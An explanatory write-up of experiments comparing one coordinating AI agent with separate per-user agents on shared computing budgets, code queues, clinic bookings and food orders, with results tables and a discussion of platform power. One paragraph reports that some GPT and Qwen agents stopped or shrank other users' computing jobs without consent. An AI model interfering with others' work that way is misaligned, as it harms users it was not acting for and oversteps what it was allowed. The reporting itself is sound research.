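In every setting, users' requests competed for something limited. Either one coordinator served all the users, or each user had an agent that could message the other agents. The researchers usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives percentages for two of the models. The clinic figures are for scenarios in which facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

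| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue: value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

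In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed by task. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the code queue, separate agents put the more valuable of two changes first in 19 to 49 per cent of cases, while the coordinator did so in at least 97 per cent. In the shared orders, someone nearly always messaged the agent placing the order about the request, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

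These scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and a group can score high even when one of its members is wronged. Some GPT and Qwen agents, but no Opus 5 agents, stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without those users' consent. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

A more serious objection to a shared agent is that it concentrates power in whoever controls it. The coordinator in these experiments had no business interests, but a booking platform would. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents run by dominant platforms to watch users more closely, favour the platform's own products and make it harder to leave. They want each user to have an agent that acts only for that user. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*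 (2025) adds that concentrating intelligence in one agent can worsen the risks from misalignment. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 participants preferred a process with agents representing diverse views over one run by a single AI, though this doesn't show which process makes better decisions.

Separate agents may not need a powerful coordinator to do well. In the computing setting, Claude teams of every size improved when an extra agent directed the others, even if it could only give advice. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5 per cent succeeded without any change. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout raised this only to 47.4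 per cent, while blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1 per cent. The block favoured no user, but the researchers could impose it because they controlled the ordering system. When agents from rival firms share a workspace, there may be nobody who can impose such a rule on all of them.
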